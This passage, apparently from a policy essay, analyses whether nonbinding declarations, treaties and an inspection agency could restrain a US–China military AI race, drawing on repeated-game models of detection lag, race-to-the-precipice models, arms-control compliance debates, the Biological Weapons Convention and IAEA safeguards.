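T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + Pδ^k/(1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good if R/(1 − δ) is no smaller than this sum. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k, which rearranges to:

**δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. δ must be at least 0.50 if the rival discovers cheating after one round, and at least 0.84 if discovery takes four. A more tempting prize makes restraint harder to sustain. With T = 20, the two thresholds rise to 0.89 and 0.97.

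The condition also shows how much delay in detecting cheating an agreement can tolerate. If δ is 0.9 and T is 5, a government will keep its promise as long as its rival would discover cheating within six rounds. If T is 20, the rival would have to discover it after one round.

The condition doesn't require the agency to have any power to punish. The rivals do the punishing, and the threat is believable because a state that knows the other is racing does better by racing too. An agency that only shortened the detection lag could therefore make restraint worthwhile where it wasn't before. (Whether anyone could detect a hidden AI programme that quickly is a separate question.)

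Faster detection also reduces how much trust a state needs. Jervis observed that an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can be analysed much like a stag hunt, and the numbers above show why. With δ = 0.9 and T = 5, each state can either race from the start or hold back until it catches the other cheating. If discovery takes one round, holding back is the better choice as long as the state sees at least a 6% chance that its rival has made the same choice. If discovery takes four rounds, that threshold rises to 36%. A declaration too weak to persuade anyone on its own might be enough if the agency could also spot violations quickly.

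The simple version leaves out false alarms. If each side responds to cheating by racing permanently, a single misread satellite photograph could end the agreement. Governments would probably want a slower, more reversible response, but that would make cheating more attractive. An agency that both sides trusted could help by clearing a state of a false accusation, which rival intelligence agencies can't easily do for each other.

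### When one lead ends the contest

The derivation assumes that the cheated state can still race when it discovers the cheating. If the cheater's hidden lead has already decided the contest by then, the other state cannot punish it in a later round, so the threat of a renewed race does not deter cheating.

American officials disagreed about how dangerous it would be if the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb first. Jervis quotes advocates of a crash programme who thought catastrophe "all but certain" in that case. Their opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. The United States could safely wait and see only if the opponents were right.

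*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this kind of time limit for two powers that agree to pause frontier AI. The leader stays ahead only if it can detect a secret advance and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, because most of its progress had come from the leader's ideas and there is less to borrow as the gap closes. Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a cheater can advance. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of compliance and to 5.7 months after two years.

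As the window shrinks, the two countries must pay for more monitoring to deter cheating, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

Gan also finds that monitoring can deter cheating even if it is not very reliable. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching the follower in time makes cheating no better for it than complying. But a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Few defence ministries would accept those odds, so monitoring that is good enough to deter a calculating rival may do little to reassure a state that fears being cheated.

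The model comes from a working paper by one economist, and its dates depend on illustrative payoffs. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and strategic control. He counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets a state gives up to inspectors. He also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive. Yet in one of his runs, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, so the cheater gains only if it can use its temporary lead.

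Very fast verification would ease the problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses agreements checked almost in real time, which might leave a cheater only hours to complete a decisive move. The argument holds only if the verification mechanism is secure.

It is far from certain that any AI lead would be decisive between nuclear powers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not make a disarming nuclear strike reliable or provide a perfect defence. (AGI usually means a system that can do a broad range of valuable tasks at least as well as people.) He argues that nobody could test such a strike realistically, and that the defender could use decoys, randomize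 its movements or take systems offline. If he is right, a state that falls behind still has its deterrent and probably has time to catch up, so the repeated game continues.

However, governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. A trusted assessment of what AI can't do might therefore be as useful as a promise of restraint, but the UN's scientific panel is not allowed to assess military systems.

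### Information can make a race more dangerous

To shorten the detection lag, an agency would have to collect information, and some formal models suggest that more information can make races riskier.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a fixed maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works safely with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity towards the winner if a rival's AI works safely.

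Take two teams with an enmity of 1, for whom a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and a maximum capability of 2. Under the model's formulas, the risk of disaster depends on what they know:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing, even about their own capability | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

A team that knows it is slightly behind can overtake the leader by dropping a few precautions. The leader knows this, so it drops some too. Teams that don't know where they stand have a weaker incentive to gamble, since each has an even chance of winning. Halving the enmity reduces the second and third figures to 19% and 23%. With five teams instead of two, the first figure rises from zero to 60%.

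Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption for two states developing a dangerous military technology. In its model, luck also affects who wins, and "decisiveness" is how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. Greater decisiveness usually makes races more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety then increases a state's chance of winning by more.

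Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities helps. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut back sharply on safety if they learn that they are close. In the main example, making capabilities public increases the risk only when decisiveness is above 6. At 6, a performance lead worth a tenth of a state's full safety effort gives that state about a 65% chance of winning. Below 6, the risk is lower when both sides' capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own.

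Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases, some of which fit better than others. The space race fits well. President Eisenhower gave low priority to launching an American satellite quickly until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. The American response to China's drone parade in 2025 looks similar.

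The missile race fits the model less well. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the American build-up on this lack of reliable information. But by 1961 the US government knew that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles to its own 40, and most of the build-up came after that, reaching more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. An agency that had published accurate Soviet figures in 1958 might have changed less than the model implies.

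In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Both could be partly right, since transparency can prevent panic over an imaginary lead but also intensify a race between rivals who are in fact evenly matched.

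These models deal with information about which state is ahead, while the detection-lag condition concerns whether a state has kept its promise. Ideally, an agency would therefore report breaches quickly without publishing a ranking of states' capabilities, though inspectors who look for breaches will inevitably learn something about capability.

### Pledges with penalties

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled pledges directly by simulating 100 developers who interact in pairs and tend to copy the strategy with the highest payoff. Safe work costs more and takes longer. In their main runs, an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but risks losing everything in a disaster. At that speed, private and collective interests conflict when the probability of disaster is between about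 33% and 78%. Below this range the group does better by taking the risk, and above it developers choose safety without being told to.

Developers in the model can pledge to work safely if their partner does too. A developer that keeps the pledge can punish a partner that breaks it by slowing the partner down, but this also slows the punisher somewhat. In the lower part of the conflict range, the most successful developers pledged, kept their word, punished cheats and worked unsafely with anyone who refused to pledge. An outside institution could punish cheats instead, with similar results. But when punishment slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat, some developers began to pledge and then cheat.

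Han and colleagues mainly compare punishment with and without pledges, so their results are much stronger evidence for voluntary commitments backed by sanctions than for declarations alone. Pledges help in the model because they identify who has agreed to be punished, which spares developers who openly take risks when risk-taking is worthwhile.

The model suits companies better than great powers, because two governments are not a population that learns by imitation, and neither can slow the other's programme just by deciding to. But each government can refuse to hold back unless the other does, as the rivals do in the repeated game.

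### Which game are the United States and China playing?

People who see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma usually assume that power is relative. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, so a state that slows down for safety while its rival races loses security by definition. The disagreement is therefore over whether governments care enough about anything besides relative power to hold back.

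Fear of a shared catastrophe is the obvious candidate. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone, while a state that wins after pausing has none. Depending on how bad the catastrophe would be and how far apart the rivals are, four situations can arise:

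- **Preemption:** both race. This includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- **Trust:** mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, as in the assurance game.
- **Safe harmony:** both pause.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with moderate technological uncertainty, their formulas put the boundary between preemption and trust at a catastrophe about 0.8 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Below that boundary, the states race and a declaration cannot stop them. Between about 0.8 and 2.2 times, a credible declaration could lead them to pause. Above about 2.2 times, both states pause. If the states are more certain that a lead in capability will bring victory, the lower boundary doubles to about 1.6, and declarations become useless over a wider range.

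*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about catastrophe. In its model, the shared disaster cancels out of the comparison between racing and waiting, so players race however large it is. The two models differ on whether a state can make itself safer by holding back. The size of the disaster matters a great deal if restraint makes a safe outcome more likely, but it gives a state no reason to wait if restraint only lets a rival cause the same disaster. Which case a government believes it is in may depend on whether it thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's.

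Roussel and colleagues cite Katzke and Futerman, and Young, who argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust problem because racing raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control. They also think governments are becoming more worried, which would make the race more of a trust problem. Much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including the Bletchley summit and the first AI safety institutes, and American policy has since turned towards speed. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it can be built safely. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their preprint treats each state as a single rational actor choosing once. But an American president with two years left may give the future less weight than the country as a whole would.

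The subversion case is hard for any agency, because no assurance from the leader will stop a laggard that sees a chance to overtake. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that the laggard's behavior depends partly on how hostile the rivals are. When they are only moderately adversarial, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. The leader might also share technology in exchange for restraint, as *The IAEA Solution* proposes. If mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides, they are instead playing Chicken, and each has a reason to announce that it will never slow down. Hegseth's public insistence on speed would make sense as a move in that game, though he may simply believe that speed is necessary.

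Nobody has measured how Washington or Beijing ranks these outcomes, and officials on both sides have reasons to misstate their preferences. The models can therefore be used to identify the conditions under which states would race or stop, but not to forecast what these two will do. Those conditions may also differ between technologies. A repeated game describes drones reasonably well because makers can copy a rival's design within months and each side can respond to the other's latest drone, so the detection lag matters. It describes superintelligence poorly if either government believes that the first to build it wins permanently.

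## Whether legal force changes what states do

In the models of racing, a promise changes what a government does if it raises trust, shortens the time it takes to detect cheating, or increases what a cheater stands to lose. The results are the same whether the promise is a treaty or a press release. Legal force can therefore matter only if it brings about one of those changes, and an unenforceable treaty can do that only indirectly.

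### What a treaty can add without enforcement

Ratification is the most visible thing that legal force adds. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so ratification shows a rival, better than a signature does, that support for restraint reaches beyond one administration. But senators can demand concessions for their votes. *Ratification Premium*, a study of the domestic politics of arms control, compares the SALT agreements of Richard Nixon and Jimmy Carter, and George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty with Barack Obama's New START. In both pairs the Republican president won ratification easily, while the Democrat faced demands for larger concessions. During the New START debate, Obama's administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. Senators could presumably ask for military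 data centres in return for ratifying an AI treaty.

Treaties also work their way into bureaucratic routine. Legislatures pass laws to carry them out, and ministries hire people whose job is to apply those laws. A 1989 American statute, for example, made it a crime to develop biological weapons. This could matter for AI, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutory requirements. If Congress had written a treaty's testing standards into law, the board couldn't touch them, whereas the testing promise in the voluntary Political Declaration has no such protection. (Congress could pass the same law without a treaty, but a treaty would give it a reason to.)

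Leaving a treaty is also a public act, whereas a government can abandon a political commitment without telling anyone. A party to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) must give three months' notice and explain why it is leaving. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how a new government with nuclear ambitions may regret that its predecessor joined, yet stay in because leaving would reveal its plans to countries that might stop it. Only North Korea withdrew in the treaty's first 50 years, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

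Reputation is probably the weakest of these mechanisms between great powers. In theory, a state that breaks one treaty will find it harder to negotiate others. But this risk deters a secret violator only if it expects to be caught, and powerful states can usually still find treaty partners. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, lawfully but over Russian objections, and still signed New START with Russia eight years later.

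### Why governments choose informal agreements

The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in 1991 that states choose informal agreements for speed, secrecy and flexibility, and to avoid ratification. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, John F. Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, which he could hardly have kept secret if he had submitted the promise to the Senate.

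In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treated law as a matter of degree. In their account, an agreement is "harder" the more strictly it obliges states, the more precisely it says what they must do, and the more authority it gives a third party to interpret or apply it. Softer agreements let a government keep more of its independence and leave room to learn when nobody knows how a problem will develop. Both advantages apply to military AI, where governments guard their programmes closely and the technology may change before a treaty enters into force.

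*The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* favours treaties, but warns that negotiations can fail or produce an unworkable treaty, and that any benefits arrive late. It credits the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty with a permanent secretariat and legitimacy that helps governments act, and notes that Uruguay relied on the treaty to defend its tobacco rules before a tribunal. The advantage in court is smaller for weapons, since armies seldom have to justify their purchases to international judges.

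Kal Raustiala argued in 2005 that whether an agreement is legally binding, what it requires and how it is monitored are separate choices, and that states often accept weaker commitments to make an agreement binding. A government that takes international law seriously will promise less if the promise is legally binding. States could therefore commit to more in a nonbinding agreement.

Ambitious promises are easier for states to make when they are nonbinding, but states still have to want to make them. The voluntary texts on military AI give little evidence that they do. These texts mostly ask for practices that many armed forces already claim to follow, and the United States and China still declined to sign the REAIM declaration.

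### Do states comply because treaties work, or because treaties ask for little?

States keep most of their treaties most of the time, even when they are unlikely to be punished for breaking them. In the early 1990s Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, both lawyers and former senior US officials, built a theory of compliance on that record. They argued that most breaches result from ambiguous treaty language, governments' lack of capacity to do what they promised, or social and economic changes, rather than from deliberate defiance.

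On this view, punishment is usually the wrong response to a breach. Sanctions are expensive, only major powers can impose them on their own, and they work best against weak countries, which makes them look illegitimate. Retaliating over a technical breach can also provoke further retaliation. Chayes and Chayes wanted the parties to treat a breach as a shared problem, and wrote that "persuasion and argument are the principal motors of this process". Their remedies were better dispute resolution, technical and financial help, and transparency. They thought transparency could deter even deliberate cheating, because a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less from it.

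If Chayes and Chayes were right, enforcement powers would add very little to an AI agency. Without them, it could still clarify what "human judgment" requires, help poorer militaries test their systems, and publish what it learned.

The best-known reply is by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, finds equally few, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that orchestras with less rehearsal time choose easier music. In the same way, governments that can't enforce hard agreements may sign easy ones and then comply with them.

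Downs and colleagues say the missing variable is the depth of cooperation, which they measure by how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements are harder to sustain because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, two countries each start with tariffs of 100% and value next year's gains at 95% of this year's. To protect a 5% tariff cut, each must be ready to punish cheating for two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

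The payoffs used earlier for the arms race give the same result. Suppose a rival discovers cheating after one round, races for n rounds in response, and then returns to restraint. The cheater gains T − R once and loses R − P in each round of punishment, so the threat deters cheating if

**T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)**

Suppose two states each earn 3 per round when both comply with an agreement and 1 when neither does, and a state that cheats while the other complies earns 5. If each state values the next round's payoff at 90% of this round's, the threat of two rounds of mutual noncompliance is enough to deter cheating. If the agreement covers something so valuable that cheating earns 20, the rival must threaten 28 rounds. Mild disapproval might be enough to make states keep a promise to notify each other of military exercises, but it would not be enough to make them keep a promise to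 forgo a decisive weapon.

The arms control record that Downs and colleagues assemble mostly fits. The first SALT agreement froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the level both sides had already reached or were building towards, and let submarine missiles increase. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%. Later treaties cut much deeper, though they had no formal provisions for enforcement. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated the whole class, and START cut long-range delivery vehicles by about 30% and warheads by 40%.

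Downs and his co-authors discount these exceptions because the Soviet political system that would have built the weapons was disappearing. This explanation fits START, signed in the Soviet Union's last months, better than the missile treaty, signed four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. The theory would also be almost impossible to refute if every deep agreement without enforcement counted as a case where states' underlying incentives had changed. Downs and his co-authors concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

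Violations offer a second test, since governments' preference for easy treaties should distort them less. There were several violations of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20%. Neither ambiguity nor incapacity explains why a state would build a ship larger than it announced. Two American aircraft carriers came in near 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, but Washington claimed a 3,000-ton allowance for protection against air and submarine attack, which looks much more like the ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes described. Downs and colleagues also cite the battleship *Yamato*, but it is a poor example because Japan gave notice in 1934, the treaty's limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and construction began the following year.

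According to a history by Robert Kaufman, the United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about or suspected. More transparency would have solved only the problem of detection.

Both sides cite the international rules on oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978, these rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, which supports the argument for transparency. Ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

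The maritime organization didn't detain any ships itself. Downs and colleagues accept such arrangements and suspect that the most effective enforcement is often decentralized, with individual states acting on their own. Their argument is therefore less damaging to a nonbinding AI agency than it first appears. The rivals can impose the penalty themselves, as in the repeated game, and the model doesn't require the original promise to be a treaty.

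### Measuring the effect of treaties

Statistics could in principle partly settle whether legal force changes what states do, but states choose which treaties to join. Suppose 90 of 100 countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and join a treaty against them. The other ten stay out, and five of them build a bomb. Members would then have a better record than non-members even though the treaty changed nothing. There is evidence of this selection bias in arms control. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the 109 states eligible for regional nuclear-weapon-free zones and found that states with military conflicts or nuclear-related resources, which have more reason or ability to seek a bomb, were less likely to ratify.

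Researchers disagree about how well statistics can correct for selection. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain international payments. Beth Simmons had found earlier that states that accepted the rule were more likely to follow it. When Von Stein accounted for unobserved reasons for accepting the rule, the commitment appeared to have little effect of its own. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that this correction rested on strong statistical assumptions, and that a treaty can both attract willing states and constrain them. They are right that selection doesn't rule out an effect, but it makes a raw difference between members and non-members nearly worthless as evidence that the treaty changed behavior.

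Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) conducted the broadest review of the evidence, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched about 24,000 records, found 224 quantitative studies and pooled results from 82 of them. The analysis covered 53 treaties. The table's counts of enforcement mechanisms come from Yun's *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*. They include only mechanisms that provide for a specific sanction or consequence imposed by a court, committee or other legal authority.

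| Policy area | Treaties | With an enforcement mechanism | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Consistently achieved intended effects |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No significant intended effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No significant intended effect in any of the four areas |

Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results; mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in these other areas are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

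That advice rests on little evidence. In the table, only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had an enforcement mechanism, and both were environmental. The review therefore includes no security treaty with enforcement, so applying its finding to weapons is an extrapolation. The trade results add little support, because those treaties worked with or without enforcement, as co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* One possible reason is that a country can respond to a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs, even if the treaty has no enforcement mechanism.

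Pooling also can't remove selection bias in the original studies. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, but Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may join human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards. To combine very different outcomes, the review converted them into a common statistic that reflects each study's sample size as well as its effect size, so the pooled result is a better guide to whether treaties have detectable effects than to how large those effects are.

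Studies that measured a treaty's impact from signing found the largest effects. Effects measured from ratification were much smaller, and Hoffman reports none from entry into force, when a treaty becomes law. He and his colleagues infer that treaties work more through socialization, the pressure and persuasion of the negotiating process, than through law. If they are right, a body that can only convene could still influence states. But governments may sign treaties after they have already decided to change, as Bush did with the Moscow Treaty, which would produce the same pattern. Smaller forums were also associated with larger effects, which does not favour a body open to all UN members.

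The evidence on the NPT is much more encouraging. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for selection by matching members in a given year with countries that were about as likely to have ratified the treaty but hadn't. Their method builds on Lupu's *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), which matches states using estimates of their preferences about treaties. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, a nearly sixfold difference.

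CSIS considers this the most credible estimate available but doubts that statistics can solve the problem. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to look like one that doesn't, so the matching may pair states that only appear similar. There have also been few nuclear programmes, and their dates are uncertain. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences between matched states would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, so some real effect is likely.

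It is harder to tell how much of the effect comes from the treaty's legal force. NPT members also accept inspections, gain access to civilian nuclear technology and risk sanctions or even attack if they cheat, and the study measures the combined effect of all this. Comparing binding and nonbinding agreements on the same subject would be more useful, but such comparisons are rare. *A Critical Evaluation of International Agreements* examined ten cross-border conservation areas in southern Africa, under four treaties, three agreements, two memoranda of understanding and a protocol. It found no correlation between the form of the agreement and how well the area performed. This is a more direct test of legal form, but ten conservation areas can't settle whether it matters for weapons.

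### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention comes close to a test of legal force alone, because it has a binding ban and almost nothing else. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had already banned the use of biological weapons in war. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, extended the ban to developing, producing and stockpiling them. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons (Global Governance Forum, 2024).

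The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty required little of the United States, since Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and ordered the stocks destroyed. It required far more of the Soviet Union, which had a programme and expanded it. In the early 1970s Moscow set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organization, to hide much of the work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

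In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit the site. They could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin publicly acknowledged the programme in 1992.

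The detection lag was 14 years, from the convention's entry into force to the defection. In the earlier example with T at 5, a threat to resume racing could deter cheating only if the lag was at most six rounds. If a round is a year, 14 years was much too long for such a threat to have deterred the Soviet government.

Chayes and Chayes's usual explanations don't fit this case. Making a vaccine doesn't require tonnes of weaponized anthrax, even though the convention permits work for protective purposes and the line between defensive and offensive research is blurred. The Soviet state also had the capacity to stop. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating as well. If the leadership shared that belief, the treaty had failed to provide the assurance that might have made restraint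 attractive. Inspections in both countries could have tested the belief.

Legal force did matter somewhat once the programme was exposed. Britain and the United States could demand that Moscow end it because it was illegal, not just because it was threatening, and in 1992 Russia agreed to visits to some of its sites. But Russia also badly needed Western help at the time, and the visits tapered off within a few years with the military laboratories still closed to visitors. In recent compliance reports, the US State Department has accused Russia of maintaining an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

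Governments began talks on a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages that included declarations, visits to facilities and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft that July. American officials argued that it wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. In December they proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed in that form.

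The first American objection had some merit. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and inspectors on a short visit might not be able to tell them apart. But the failure left states to rely on voluntary reports and national intelligence. The convention's complaint procedure has been no substitute. Russia was the first state to use it, in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running biological weapons laboratories. Only China voted with Russia in the Security Council for an investigation.

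The convention's history suggests that turning an AI declaration into a treaty without changing its content would bring states limited benefits. They would gain advance notice of withdrawals, perhaps some domestic legislation, and firmer grounds for complaint if a violation came to light. But they would be no more likely to find a secret programme, and they would probably wait years for the text.

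Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States would give up biological weapons had no legal force, but it began the biggest confirmed reduction in the early history of the Biological Weapons Convention. His advisers had concluded that these weapons added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons, so the country could do without them. Neither the US nor the Chinese government currently thinks it can do without military AI.

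## Inspection without power to enforce: the International Atomic Energy Agency

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the nuclear regime has inspectors as well as a legal ban. The inspectors come from the IAEA, founded in 1957. Most of their inspections rest on binding agreements, but the agency cannot force a state to honour them. People who want a similar agency for AI tend to miss one of these two facts. Some think the IAEA can stop a state from building a bomb, while others see that it can't and conclude that it must rely on voluntary cooperation.

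### Advisory standards and binding safeguards

The IAEA publishes safety standards for nuclear power and other uses of radiation, which it describes as not legally binding on countries. Governments apply them at their own discretion, often by writing them into national regulations. The agency itself has to follow them in its own operations and when it helps a country. A nonbinding AI agency could publish standards in the same way from its first day.

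IAEA inspectors have no rights on a country's territory until the state consents. The NPT obliges every member without nuclear weapons to give that consent by concluding a safeguards agreement with the agency. Under its statute, the agency applies safeguards to projects it has assisted, or at the request of the states concerned. The statute's provision for "access at all times to all places and data" covers only what a state has agreed to place under safeguards.

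The agency's own penalties are mild. If a state fails to correct a breach, the Board of Governors can cut off the agency's assistance and ask the state to return materials and equipment the agency gave it. On the Board's recommendation, two-thirds of the members voting in the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's privileges. A state that receives little help from the agency loses little from these penalties. A state can also leave the agency by written notice, as North Korea did in 1994.

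### From a declaration to the Security Council

In an NPT member without nuclear weapons, safeguards work roughly as follows:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and sends the agency design information for the facilities that handle it. It must give preliminary information about a new facility as soon as it decides to build one.
2. Operators keep accounts for each area of a plant. They take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they physically find. Any gap is "material unaccounted for".
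3. Inspectors seal containers and install cameras, so that they don't have to measure everything again on each visit.
4. They return to count items, check the books, take samples and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work.
5. Analysts in Vienna compare the results with the declaration and with other information, such as satellite images, and draw a conclusion about the country.
6. If inspectors find a breach, the director general passes their report to the Board, whose 35 member states decide by simple majority whether the country has failed to comply.
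7. The Board tells the country to put things right and reports it to all IAEA members, the General Assembly and the Security Council.

The IAEA plans its safeguards on the assumption that states may cheat at any stage. Its 2022 safeguards glossary lists methods such as falsifying records, replacing fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection.

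Measurement error also limits what accounting can detect. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, considers a pilot plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of used reactor fuel a year. About 1% of the fuel is plutonium, so the plant handles about 800 kilograms of it. Measurement errors of 0.5 to 1% leave 4 to 8 kilograms unaccounted for each year. At a commercial plant ten times as large, 40 to 80 kilograms a year could go missing within the normal margin of error.

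Inspectors could investigate smaller discrepancies, but then honest operators would set off more false alarms. According to the IAEA's 2001 glossary, the agency usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. At 5%, 200 tests of honest operators would produce about ten false alarms. Safeguards reduce the danger that a false alarm will restart a race, because inspectors look into a discrepancy before any government has to respond to it.

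### Detecting a diversion before it becomes a bomb

Safeguards formally aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. How quickly inspectors must detect a diversion depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into bomb parts if it had secretly prepared everything else. The figures below come from the 2001 glossary, and the 2022 edition keeps the same quantities and conversion times.

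| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unused fuel or pure compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

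(Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7%.)

These goals limit how long detection should take. The agency estimates how long a cheater would need to gain a decisive advantage, then schedules inspections to discover the cheating within that time.

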